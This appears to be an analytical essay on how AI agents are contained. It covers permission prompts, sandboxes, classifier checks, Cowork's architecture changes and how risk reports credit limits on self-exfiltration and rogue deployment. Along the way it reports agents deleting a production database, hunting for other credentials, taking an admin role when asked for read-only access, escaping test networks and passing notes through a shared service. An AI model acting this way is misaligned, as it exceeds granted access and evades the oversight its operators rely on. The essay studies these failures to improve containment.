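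Users are entitled to add these rules, each of which loosens an enforced limit. Someone may write one for an afternoon's work, but it stays in the settings file until somebody removes it.

Anthropic's study of autonomy found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they still supervise the agent by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. That works for mistakes a user can undo, but the agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to interrupt.

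Even a user who read every prompt would have missed some actions. Anthropic writes that between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code in a downloaded project run before the user had agreed to trust it. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading a project's settings.

### A sandbox, then a second model

In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, which cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the operating system blocks the agent's commands, and any programs they start, from changing files outside the working folder or contacting unapproved servers.

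The sandbox added enforcement, but its boundary still depends partly on the user, who gets a prompt when the agent tries to contact a new server and may allow the connection. Users who see fewer prompts may read each one more carefully, but Anthropic has not reported whether they do.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A user whose work needs both the network and the host has a reason to turn off the permission prompts and work without the sandbox or the prompts.

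Anthropic released auto mode for those users in March 2026. A second model, used as a classifier, checks riskier actions before they run and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or outside what the user asked for. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study in which testers had refused 13.6%.

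Whether auto mode tightens or loosens a limit depends on what the user did before. It adds a check for users who had turned off all prompts, and it suspends users' own broad approval rules until they switch to another mode. But if a user had read every prompt carefully, it replaces their review with that of a model that makes mistakes. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. It usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed, for example because of an earlier approval of something similar. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for careful reviewers, and it still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

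Anthropic made the switch anyway because few users review carefully. It looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The experiment with paid testers is better evidence because the people and the classifier judged the same commands.

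### Cowork's agent moves out of its virtual machine

The first version of Claude Cowork ran everything inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, including the agent loop (the software that passes messages between the model and its tools). No program outside the virtual machine was authorized to grant the agent an exception, which Anthropic considered an advantage over Claude Code. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork did not work at all. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside, so that Claude could still answer the user and help fix the problem.

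Anthropic judged the move's effect on security to be minimal because the virtual machine still enforces file and network limits on any code the agent runs. That is correct for code, but the agent loop also reads and writes files in the user's chosen folders and fetches web pages. After the move, it did this directly on the user's computer, where a permission system in the application enforced the rules, according to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*. The move therefore loosened an enforced limit. The rules stayed the same, but only Anthropic's own application enforced them for these actions, and Anthropic's lesson from the Cowork allowlist failure was that its own software was the part most likely to break.

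Anthropic also moved local connectors out of the virtual machine. A connector is a program that links the agent to another service or source of data. Anthropic calls them MCP servers, after the Model Context Protocol, a standard for building such links. Inside the virtual machine, connectors were hard to audit and tended to break when Anthropic updated the machine. Some could not work there because they had to communicate with other programs on the computer, such as a database. Anthropic argues that the risk is acceptable because a local connector is like any other software a person chooses to install, and a company's administrators can decide which ones to permit.

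This change loosened an enforced limit, because the virtual machine no longer confined the connectors. Anthropic also removed an unconfigured limit as a side effect of making connectors more dependable. An agent that could not query a local database, because no connector for the database would run, could do so once the user installed one.

By October 2026 the arrangement had changed again.

| Part of Cowork | First version | June 2026 | Default in October 2026 |
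|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Directly on the user's computer | Temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Code the agent runs | The same virtual machine | Virtual machine on the user's computer | The same temporary sandbox |
| Local connectors | The same virtual machine | Directly on the user's computer | Directly on the user's computer, through the desktop app |

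The October version adds enforcement by sending all traffic from the sandbox through a proxy that the sandbox cannot reconfigure or bypass, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. The earlier repair to the allowlist ran inside the virtual machine. The October version also keeps passwords for connectors out of the sandbox.

An agent in this stronger sandbox can still act on the user's computer if the desktop app is open. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* lists local files, local connectors, the browser and "computer use", a feature that lets the agent see the screen and operate the mouse and keyboard. *Inside Claude Cowork*, by the security firm Pluto Security, points out that computer use ran outside the virtual machine in the desktop version and that Anthropic told users so. Before the feature existed, the agent could not click a button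 in the user's accounting program because it had no way to click anything, but now it can if the user turns the feature on.

Anthropic wrote in May that it had designed Cowork so that a misbehaving agent could reach nothing on the computer except the user's chosen folder, "until the user adds connectors". In the first version, the virtual machine enforced the folder limit. After the agent loop moved out of the virtual machine, the machine enforced that limit only when the agent ran code, and Anthropic's application had to enforce it when the agent read or wrote files directly. The absence of connectors is an unconfigured limit, which any user can remove in a few clicks.

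### Connectors that change after approval

A local connector stays the same until somebody updates it, and a cautious company can read its code and keep to one version. A remote connector, like a website, can change after the company has approved it. For example, a calendar connector might only read appointments when it is approved. If its provider later adds a function for sending invitations, that removes an unconfigured limit on the company's agent without anyone at the company doing anything.

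Anthropic keeps reviewing the connectors in its own directory and advises customers to treat all others as untrusted and try them on fake data first. A trial before approval can't catch later changes, so customers have to repeat it for connectors from outside the directory. Cowork offers some enforcement because, according to Anthropic, administrators can switch off the "always allow" option for cloud sessions. Users then have to approve each sensitive use of a tool, but they tend to approve such prompts without reading them.

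A company can also add a connection and an enforced limit together. When Anthropic launched a web version of Claude Code in October 2025, it let the agent send code to GitHub but kept the user's GitHub credentials outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, a proxy holds the credentials and checks each request, for instance to confirm that the agent is changing only the branch (the working copy of the code) that the user selected. The proxy blocks most other uses of the connection.

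### Permissions at four companies

Other companies also gave their agents this much access. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

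Meyers, who runs the law firm Akerman, reports in *A CEO Perspective on METR’s Frontier AI Risk Findings* that METR saw none of the four companies strictly limit permissions across all their agents or require a person to review all the agents' work. Agents typically ran with about the same permissions as whoever had launched them. One company gave its agents separate login credentials with their own access limits.

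An agent that inherits its user's permissions gains access whenever the user does. If an engineer joins a new project and receives the password to its database, the engineer's agent can use the database too, even though whoever granted the access was thinking about the engineer. If the agent has separate credentials, somebody has to decide to give it access. Anthropic has not settled which approach is better in general and thinks the answer may be a mixture. Cowork's virtual machine already gets a token that has narrower access than the user's and that Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user.

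METR's finding has limits, partly because a company without a universal rule may still restrict its most sensitive systems. The companies could redact information or leave the exercise without announcement, and METR says it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. The assessment predates the summer's incidents, after which OpenAI and Anthropic tightened some of their environments. METR tentatively plans to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

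Meyers also cites a METR survey in which roughly 40% of people who work with advanced agents said they let the agents run any command for low-stakes work. The figure probably comes from a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) ran between February and April and that included questions on agent permissions. If so, it does not describe staff at the four companies. More than a third of the respondents were academics or PhD students, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

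The 40% figure, though rough, matters because a low-stakes task doesn't limit what the agent can reach. The PocketOS agent was working on a test copy of the system, a low-stakes task, but it held a token that gave access to the live database. An agent that can run any command can use any credentials it finds on the machine, however trivial its task.

### How missing access gets supplied

Anthropic's study of autonomy found that about 12% of the times Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to request missing credentials, tokens or access. Each of these stops reflects an unconfigured limit that lasts until the user answers. Anthropic does not report how often users granted these requests, but a user in the middle of a task has an obvious reason to do so.

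Agents sometimes seek more access without asking. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to log in to a service and began searching the computer for other keys that might work. In another internal case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control over the account. Auto mode blocked that request. Without such a check, anyone who used the role later would have had that control.

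A hypothetical example shows how several grants of access add up. An agent writes a weekly report on a company's servers. According to its safety case, it cannot change the live system because it can only read logs. In March an engineer connects it to the ticket system so that it can report faults. In May the ticket system's vendor adds a function that lets a ticket restart a server. In June, to avoid restarting a stuck job by hand, a colleague gives the agent a token that also covers every other job. The safety case has been wrong since May. The engineer, the vendor and the colleague each made a sensible change to something they were responsible for, and none of them needed to open the safety case.

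If a mechanism outside the agent had blocked all its attempts to change the live system, the new ticket function and the token would both have failed. The colleague would then have had to ask whoever managed that mechanism, who would probably have known why it was there. People loosen enforced limits too, as Anthropic did with Cowork. But Anthropic's engineers knew they were moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine, considered the drawbacks and wrote down their reasons, so others can challenge those reasons.

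A missing tool or credential has no such manager. The person who supplies it is usually trying to fix a problem with the agent's work, and the safety argument that relied on its absence is in a document somebody else wrote, perhaps months earlier. None of these companies has said that it leaves its safety arguments unrevised in this way. This is an inference from how the access grew. Anthropic does email the administrators of its largest customers before it makes auto mode their default, and those customers have to switch on Cowork's cloud sessions themselves. But the email doesn't require anyone to find the old assessment and check which of its sentences are still true.

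A company that assessed Cowork in June 2026 would have read that the agent loop ran on each employee's own computer. By October, Anthropic had rewritten the same page to say that sessions run on its servers by default, which left any assessment based on the June version out of date.

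## How safety cases and risk reports count what an agent cannot reach

Assessments go out of date unnoticed partly because their authors rarely have to write down what makes each "cannot" true. A safety case template, which tells an author what to state and what evidence to bring, could require this. So could a risk report, in which an AI company argues that a particular model is unlikely to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has published several risk reports since 2025, and it has relied less on what Claude cannot reach in each successive one.

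### Control-based and intrinsic claims

In January 2026 Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, proposed a scheme for building safety cases from reusable parts, based on a review of 112 studies. One type of claim in the scheme, the *capability-limited* claim, is that a system is safe because there is something it cannot do. Such a claim is *control-based* if it depends on a design choice outside the model, such as disabling a tool or a network connection, and *intrinsic* if it depends on the model itself, such as a lack of some knowledge or a trained tendency to refuse.

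They give a sample sentence for each of four types of control-based claim: the system cannot send commands to industrial equipment, it cannot connect to outside databases or the internet, it can run only approved tools in an isolated environment, and it handles only text.

An author can fill in any of these without saying whether anything would block the action if someone supplied the missing tool. Lee and colleagues' sentence about the internet is true both of an agent behind a firewall and of one on an open network that has no browser and cannot run code. They probably have blocking mechanisms in mind, since they write of design choices that "enforce operational containment".

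They classify claims by whether a refusal comes from inside or outside the model. A claim is intrinsic if training produces the refusal and control-based if a filter around the model produces it. An enforced limit must both sit outside the agent and block the attempt. The classification covers the first condition but leaves the second to the author. A rule in the prompt has no obvious place in the scheme, because nobody trained it into the model and no filter applies it.

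Lee and colleagues' rule about evidence does better, because they want someone to inspect the mechanism behind a capability-limited claim or test it adversarially. Anyone who looks for the mechanism behind "cannot connect to the internet" and finds none has discovered an unconfigured limit. A connection attempt from each machine would also have exposed the open network in Anthropic's security tests. A careful author who followed the rule would usually learn which kind of limit the claim depends on, but the scheme has no place to record it.

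The difference between an enforced limit and a merely unconfigured one matters most in a control argument, which has three premises: the system could do serious harm but is restricted from using those abilities, nobody will modify it so that it can use them, and nobody will steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The owner of a firewall can support the second premise by naming the people who may change its rules, but if an agent merely lacks a tool, the agent's owner has to vouch for everyone who could supply one.

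Lee and colleagues class this as deductive reasoning. Their example is that a system with no external network access cannot exfiltrate sensitive data, meaning copy it out without authorisation. This argument fails if the premise is false, and a false premise can look true. For example, OpenAI's agents had no direct connection to the internet but reached it through the package service. Lee and colleagues warn that deduction needs stable premises and is rarely sufficient where behavior is hard to predict.

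They also expect systems to change. One of their patterns lists new tools among the changes that can invalidate old evidence and calls for a formal procedure for each update. This works if people recognise that they are making an update, but an engineer who connects an agent to the ticket system so that it can report faults may not. At most 10% of the studies they reviewed linked safety claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment. The one case they work through in full, an AI reviewer of government tenders, uses a comparison with human reviewers, so it doesn't test the capability-limited claims.

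### Self-exfiltration in three reports

Anthropic organises its risk reports differently, around the ways a model's own misaligned actions could enable a later catastrophe. It completed the first, a pilot about Claude Opus 4, in October 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) followed in April and covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model available only to selected customers. Anthropic judged the risk "very low but not negligible" for the first two models and "very low, but higher than for previous models" for Claude Mythos Preview.

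Two of the pathways appear in all three reports and depend heavily on access. In *self-exfiltration*, the model copies its weights to an outside server and runs there without safeguards. In a *persistent rogue internal deployment*, it starts a copy of itself on Anthropic's computers, with fewer safeguards, and keeps it running unmonitored. For each pathway, Anthropic lists the factors that make harm unlikely and rates how much reassurance each factor provides.

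These are the ratings for self-exfiltration.

| Factor | What kind of thing it is | Opus 4 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security on the model weights | Enforced limit | Moderate | Weak | Weak (rated together with other measures) |
| Staff or monitors would detect an attempt | Detection | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| The model is unlikely to try | Disposition | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
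| The model could not sustain itself outside | Lack of skill | Moderate | Weak | Not listed |
| An escaped model could do limited harm | Stakes | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Only the measures in the first row limit what the model can reach. For Opus 4, these were mainly strict caps on how fast data could leave the data centres and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic thought they gave "fairly strong assurances" against agents less capable than a human expert. It had not tested this directly, but considered it unlikely, "though not impossible", that an agent with a typical technical employee's permissions could get the weights out without being stopped.

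Four months later, Anthropic rated the same factor weak. It gives no reason beside the rating, and nothing suggests that it had loosened the controls, since bandwidth caps appear in all three reports. The first rating treated the controls as reassuring only against an agent below expert level. The agents had since improved, which is the most likely explanation for the change. An enforced limit can therefore lose much of its weight in a safety argument even when the mechanism does not change.

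A bandwidth cap also protects large amounts of data much better than small ones. The weights of a large model take up several terabytes, so a cap makes copying them slow and easy to notice, but a password or a short message still gets through easily.

The ratings for disposition and stakes need to be read together. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 tried to copy itself out only in unusual situations, after a long conversation had led it to believe that this was the ethical choice. But when testers placed it on an outside server, as if it had already escaped, it was very likely to pursue whatever goals its prompt set and seemed unlikely to report its situation. Its good disposition would therefore mostly help before an escape. Anthropic argues that an escaped model could do relatively little, and that catching one in the act might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would add. This judgment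 about consequences gives no reason to think the model would stay inside.

### Rogue internal deployment

The network boundary does not block the second pathway, because a copy that runs on Anthropic's own machines never has to leave the network. The copy needs computing power and permission to start jobs, which is close to what a working agent already has.

| Factor | What kind of thing it is | Opus 4 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
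|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to start one | Disposition | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| It is unlikely to use one for harm | Disposition | Not listed | Not listed | Moderate |
| It lacks the skill | Lack of skill | Moderate | Not listed | Not listed |
| Monitoring would catch the attempt | Mainly detection | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Security practices would expose a running copy | Detection | Weak | Not listed | Not listed |
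| Staff would notice the computing power it used | Detection | Weak | Weak | Weak |

No enforced limit has its own row. The closest is human review of code before it enters Anthropic's shared codebases, which Anthropic counts as part of monitoring. For Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that its security practices would make it very hard to launch a long-running process without it becoming visible to the user whose permissions launched it. That visibility helps only if the user checks for such processes.

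The first row falls to "weak" because Anthropic found it plausible that Mythos Preview would start such a copy simply to finish a task, for example to get around a permission or a usage cap. A limit in one place can thus give an agent a reason to look for a way around it elsewhere.

In both pathways for Mythos Preview, every factor rated above weak concerns the model's disposition or the harm it could do afterwards. Anthropic's low estimate of the risk therefore depends far more on the model being unlikely to try than on anything that would stop it. Anthropic acknowledges that alignment is "very sensitive to the details of finetuning", the later stage of training, so the finding may not carry over to the next model. By September, Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5 had shown how much two models of the same family could differ.

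METR reviewed the first two of these reports, with access to unredacted versions, in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (completed in March 2026). Both times, it agreed that the two pathways added little risk and rated Anthropic's reasoning on them "sufficient". Its main objections to the February report were that the alignment tests might not be sensitive enough and that the report needed better evidence of the upper limit of the model's skill.

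METR's agreement deserves considerable weight, because it asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and got two significant issues fixed. But Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the March review, an arrangement METR wants to move away from. METR also wrote that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Neither organisation knew then about the January break-in by an early version of the model, though that happened in a security test rather than in public use.

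### Where missing access counted for more

Anthropic does not give a rating in either table to anything the model lacks only because nobody has supplied it. Such limits did get credit in the pathways that concern other organisations.

One risk is that a model many officials use gradually distorts the information reaching a government's decision-makers. For Opus 4, Anthropic rated "restricted affordances" as a strong factor against this risk, reasoning that governments adopt new technology cautiously and so would not use the model widely enough for its preferences to matter. In February Anthropic lowered the rating to moderate, with nearly the same reasoning. Low government use is an unconfigured limit, because nothing would block wider use if a government chose it.

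Anthropic treated rival AI developers similarly. It did not expect them to give Claude broad access for sensitive internal work, and it rated this "moderate" for Opus 4 and "weak" for Opus 4.6. Its terms of service forbid using Claude to develop competing frontier models, but Anthropic says customers' privacy limits how well it can enforce them. In the pilot, Anthropic also said that customers who build on its API "can connect Claude to whatever powerful affordances they like".

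So Anthropic gave its highest rating for missing access in a setting where it had little control over that access and poor visibility of it. The rating is more reasonable than it sounds, because a large number of officials would have to change how they work before a model could sway many government decisions, which takes time and is hard to do unnoticed. A coding agent's lack of a credential is also an unconfigured limit, but an engineer can remove it in a minute.

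The weakness is that Anthropic might not hear about the change. For governments, Anthropic dealt with this by stating that the whole report would be in doubt if credible evidence emerged that a major government where Claude is deployed had come to rely on a language model in this way. METR asked for an equivalent condition for rival developers and classed its absence as a significant issue. It argued that if a rival used Claude at scale with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's, the model might have better opportunities for sabotage there, and the case for low risk would be much weaker.

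The April report omits both pathways. Anthropic left out every pathway that depended on outside use because Mythos Preview was not on general sale. The omission therefore rests on a decision about who could buy the model rather than a technical barrier such as a firewall, and a wider release would make those pathways relevant again.

### What Mythos Preview could already reach

Anthropic writes that it uses Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent inside the company and that the model has the opportunity to perform most of the actions in the pathways. Anthropic says it "cannot rely solely on limited affordances" to rule out any of the pathways. That fits METR's finding from the same spring that agents at AI companies typically ran with the permissions of whoever launched them.

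In February, Anthropic considered what would happen if an Opus 4.6 agent came across text that turned it against its users. It thought the agent would be "very unlikely" to have the affordances to cause a catastrophe within a single context window. The April report repeats that passage almost word for word but omits the clause about affordances.

The one remaining exclusion was that Mythos Preview "does not have permission to manage access controls". This exclusion is important because an agent that could grant itself access could remove many of the other limits. The quoted wording would fit either an enforced limit, where the access system would reject the model's attempt to change access controls, or an unconfigured one, where nobody has so far given an agent that role, and Anthropic doesn't say which it is.

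Anthropic also relied on the sandboxes in which the model acts during training and evaluation. These are "not supposed" to have general access to the company's computing clusters, but Anthropic admits that they may sometimes be misconfigured in a way that would let an attacker as competent as Mythos Preview escape. It still thought the model "somewhat likely to fail" to break out, because staff were increasingly using Mythos Preview to find the weaknesses first. Anthropic notes that this reasoning holds only if the model does not withhold what it finds.

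A sandbox that is meant to be closed but is sometimes open is an assumed limit until somebody checks it, and here the model it was meant to confine had to do part of the checking. The caution in April was justified, because within four months Anthropic learned that test environments it had believed closed were connected to the internet.

For the most autonomous work inside the company, Anthropic used either a sandbox or a second model that blocks risky actions. It had not evaluated either against the pathways. It thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of them, since the model had already got past earlier versions for harmless purposes. Anthropic still believed that they "slightly reduce" the chance that a harmful attempt would succeed, make the model less inclined to try, and make an attempt harder to hide. It made the same claim for the sandbox, which refuses actions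 under fixed rules, as for the second model, which makes a judgment each time.

The controls on the weights are more solid and count as enforced limits. Cloud storage rules prevent anyone from writing the weights to places outside Anthropic's perimeter, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved networks even if they carry a valid credential. A stolen token is therefore meant to be useless on a thief's own computer.

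But Anthropic designed these controls to withstand criminal groups, corporate spies and "unsophisticated insiders". Sophisticated insiders are out of scope, and Anthropic defines them by access rather than skill, as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. If the definition applies to agents too, the controls were not built to stop an agent with an engineer's permissions on those systems. Anthropic also says that Mythos Preview is "occasionally granted relatively sensitive internal access". Each such grant removes an unconfigured limit and may also make the enforced limits less trustworthy.

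### Several kinds of limit under one heading

These documents often combine limits that would fail in different ways. In February, Anthropic supported its case with a sentence saying that many sensitive resources, such as the weights, are protected against some forms of insider risk, and that it expected Opus 4.6 not to receive higher security permissions than a single employee without further safeguards. The first claim describes mechanisms, while the second predicts what Anthropic's staff will decide to grant, and the sentence doesn't indicate that anything would block them from granting more.

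METR initially objected to this sentence for a different reason, though it classed the objection as minor. It mostly agreed with the sentence, but pointed out that Claude works in so many parts of the company that it presumably has far more places to look for flaws or extra privileges than any one employee. Permissions that are each no higher than one person's can together give Claude more reach than one person has. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report.

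The self-exfiltration ratings show the same tendency. For Opus 4, security on the weights and the odds of detection had separate ratings. For Mythos Preview, a single rating of "weak" covers security on the weights, other blocking measures and some of the monitoring. A reader cannot tell how much reassurance would remain if someone raised the bandwidth cap for a legitimate transfer, or if the monitoring failed while the cap held.

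Anthropic could reply that it only has to reach an overall judgment and that it deliberately combines many imperfect safeguards. It also redacts some details for security and commercial reasons, which makes the public reports less specific than the originals. And a "weak" rating already signals that readers shouldn't rely on the factor. This is a good answer for the April report, but a less good one for the first report, which rated restricted affordances "strong". With that rating, it matters a great deal whether a mechanism or a habit keeps access narrow.

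In its March review, METR recommended a broad analysis of how people at Anthropic use AI systems and what opportunities for sabotage those systems have. Such an analysis would be well suited to recording what prevents each action. Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* (February 2026) summarises the current safeguards against sabotage as monitoring, security controls and alignment audits. The summary does not mention withheld access.

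### Would a plan spread unnoticed?

Another of Anthropic's arguments about reach concerns what one running copy of a model, or instance, can pass on to others. Several of the pathways would need many instances to act together. In both 2026 reports, Anthropic argues that somebody would notice the wide spread of either an unusual piece of text that makes a model misaligned or a complex plan that tells different instances what to do.

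The argument is that, to influence others, an instance would have to use the channels it has, such as changing shared code, sending internal messages or asking users to post something online. All of these carry text that automated monitors or employees read. If something substantial reached hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one person would probably come across it. The first attempt would probably fail to spread or be detected. Most of the harm in these pathways would take days or could be reversed, so staff would have time to stop it.

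This argument depends on a list of communication channels and on the belief that the list is complete. It includes no mechanism that prevents agents from communicating, so the limit on their communication is an assumed limit.

METR raised three objections to the February version. It accepted the reasoning for use inside Anthropic, but thought Anthropic had ignored the possibility that misalignment could spread among instances outside the company and then come back in. It wanted Anthropic to separate the claim that people would catch a large spread from the claim that an uncaught one would not be catastrophic. It also noted that whatever made the agents misaligned might do the same to the monitors, which are AI models too. METR withdrew the first two objections after Anthropic's revisions and kept the third as a minor issue.

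The April version addresses outside channels directly. Anthropic concedes that agents on the open internet would face less monitoring, but considers the risk low because few people had access to Mythos Preview and anything returning to Anthropic would meet the same oversight as before. The April version also adds a concession that text might be impossible to interpret or that models might "discover unmonitored channels".

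It calls this remaining risk low too, because Mythos Preview did not seem to encode its reasoning during training and recent models often struggle to write complex ciphers that a monitor could not decode. These findings suggest that a monitor could understand the messages it sees, but they don't make agents less likely to find an unmonitored channel.

Five weeks after Anthropic published that report, OpenAI's agents began exchanging notes in their shared package service. They could write in ordinary language instead of a cipher because nobody had thought of the service as a communication channel, and the early notes spread.

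Anthropic's prediction that a person would come across the messages was right at OpenAI, where staff noticed them weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But Anthropic's argument also requires that seeing the messages leads someone to stop the agents, and at OpenAI it didn't.

The comparison has limits, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a hacking test, on a research model trained to be persistent. Anthropic was writing about Mythos Preview in deployments with the monitoring it describes, and that monitoring covers most agentic use by its staff. In Anthropic's own security incidents, the models did not coordinate with other agents.

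However, OpenAI's message boards developed during training and evaluation, and Anthropic writes that its main monitoring system does not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations. Separate checks apply to training, and Anthropic logs most activity in both settings, so staff could investigate afterwards. Anthropic's argument about everyday internal use therefore still holds, with one fewer reason to support it, but OpenAI's experience gives no support for extending that argument to training and evaluation.

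Anthropic considered the outside channel low-risk because Mythos Preview had few users. But in AISI's July tests, which included only 122 runs, some agents picked up accounts and materials that earlier agents had left on GitHub.

### When a report stops applying

In February Anthropic listed 13 claims that its conclusion depended on and gave an example of what would cast doubt on each. This is close to what a safety case needs. Two of the claims concern access: the one about governments, and the claim that ordinary security measures make the weights difficult to exfiltrate. The second would be in doubt if a model of similar ability managed to exfiltrate them or if Anthropic discovered further weaknesses in its controls.

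Most of the other entries concern the model, for example a newly trained version, a jump in ability or a worrying result in an alignment test. A few concern how Anthropic uses it, such as a new model working where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it does. No entry covers giving an existing agent inside Anthropic a new tool, credential or permission, although agents' access at the company mostly grew that way.

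The April report has no such list. Anthropic says it is likely to repeat the analysis for new training runs that could plausibly change its conclusion. Under its current policy, it also expects to publish a company-wide risk report every three to six months, which would eventually cover a change in access. Between reports, an argument that depended on the agent lacking a credential could be wrong for months, with no training run to prompt a review.

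## What the cases share, and how much each kind of limit should count

The table compares seven limits that failed with one that a company's own staff removed on purpose.

| Case | Limit relied on | Kind | What ended it | Time to discovery | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent will change nothing | Instructed | The agent ran a command and the database accepted it | Days at most | Separate development and live databases |
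| Anthropic's security tests, 2026 | The test network is closed | Assumed | Nothing, since it was open from the start | About three months for the April run, seven for the January run | A check before every test, then no internet for internal tests |
| AISI's test, July 2026 | Models will leave outsiders alone | None, only an expectation | Agents turned an approved connection on outsiders | Three days | Tighter network controls and live monitoring |
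| DSEwiki, spring 2026 | Agents can read the web but not write to it | Enforced, on a false premise | A site accepted edits through read requests | About four weeks | Less outgoing access across OpenAI's research clusters |
| Claude Cowork | Code can contact only approved addresses | Enforced, but the rule was too broad | An approved address took uploads to any account | Unknown; an outsider reported it | A check on the credential as well as the address |
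| OpenAI, messages between agents, 2026 | Agents on separate tasks cannot communicate | Partly enforced, partly unconfigured | A shared service stored what agents wrote | Two weeks, though the messages went on until July | Removal of the service |
| OpenAI, internet access, 2026 | Agents cannot reach the internet | Enforced | Software flaws nobody knew about | Days in May, 11 days in July | Two separate layers of network controls |
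| Claude inside Anthropic, 2025–26 | Claude cannot take down an internal service | Probably unconfigured | Staff gave it the access | None needed | None |

In all seven failures, people trusted a limit to do more than it did. Cowork's allowlist checked addresses, but Anthropic's engineers relied on it to stop files from leaving.

The cases differ most in how hard it was to get past the limit. Replit's agent needed one command, and the models in Anthropic's tests only had to use an existing connection. OpenAI's agents had to find several unknown flaws to get online, and then another one after the repair. The table can't give a failure rate for any kind of limit. It leaves out nearly every occasion when a mechanism worked, because blocked attempts rarely make the news, and it leaves out cases where somebody supplied a missing tool and no harm followed. So although three of the seven failures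 involve fully enforced limits, they don't show that enforcement is no better than other kinds of limit.

Discovery took longest where the limit was only assumed, probably because people don't monitor a connection they believe doesn't exist. Discovery also depended on who was harmed. Lemkin lost his own data, which was hard to miss, but the companies that Claude broke into had not noticed, and Anthropic had no reason to look. At OpenAI, staff saw the messages within two weeks and let the tests run, so slow discovery wasn't the main problem.

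Most of the owners responded by adding or tightening a mechanism outside the agent. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around 1 October, after changing its network controls, monitoring and test design. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard at AISI. So owners largely agree about what to add after a failure, but there is more disagreement about how much credit a limit deserves beforehand in an argument that a system is safe.

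### Crediting only what holds whatever the agent does

After its July incident, AISI wrote that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries." Taken strictly, this means a safety case may count only limits that hold whatever the agent does, so it cannot count missing tools, instructions or the model's good character.

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, show what it takes to prove such a limit. Nobody can prove much about how a large language model will behave, but the harness around it is ordinary software, which programmers know how to verify. Moon and Varshney therefore replace the model with an empty procedure that may return any action the harness accepts. If the harness follows its rules whatever this procedure returns, it will also follow them with a confused model, or with a hostile one far more capable than any that exists.

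At each step the harness is in some state *s* and receives an action *a*. It produces an event *e*, such as opening a file (or no effect, if it rejects the action), and moves to a new state *s′*. The safety policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) that has to be true at every step. The proof has three parts:

1. A short specification of a safe harness satisfies Π at every step, for every possible sequence of actions.
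2. The actual design and the specification start in matching states. Whenever the design takes a step, the specification can take a matching step with the same action, which leaves the two in matching states again.
3. If a step in the specification is safe, so is the matching step in the design.

It follows step by step that the design stays safe at every step, however long the agent runs. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, checks the argument and compiles the verified code into the Python program that runs.

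Moon and Varshney tried this on PocketFlow, a deliberately small agent framework whose interface has only four kinds of action. Their policy lets the agent read files only inside one folder, call only tools on an allowlist, and take at most a set number of steps. They used Claude models to write the specifications and proofs, and Dafny accepted the final proof in all four runs, which covered two example agents. They believe this is the first proof of its kind for an agent framework.

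The guarantee depends on what Moon and Varshney call *effect exclusivity*, the assumption that all the agent's effects on the outside world pass through the verified interface. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that can also reach a file or a network directly, and it doesn't cover flaws in the underlying operating system. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that went undetected for nearly a decade, as a reason to keep an ordinary sandbox as well. The proof also guarantees little if one of the permitted actions is "run any command", because that action includes almost everything else, and most coding agents in use today have such an action.

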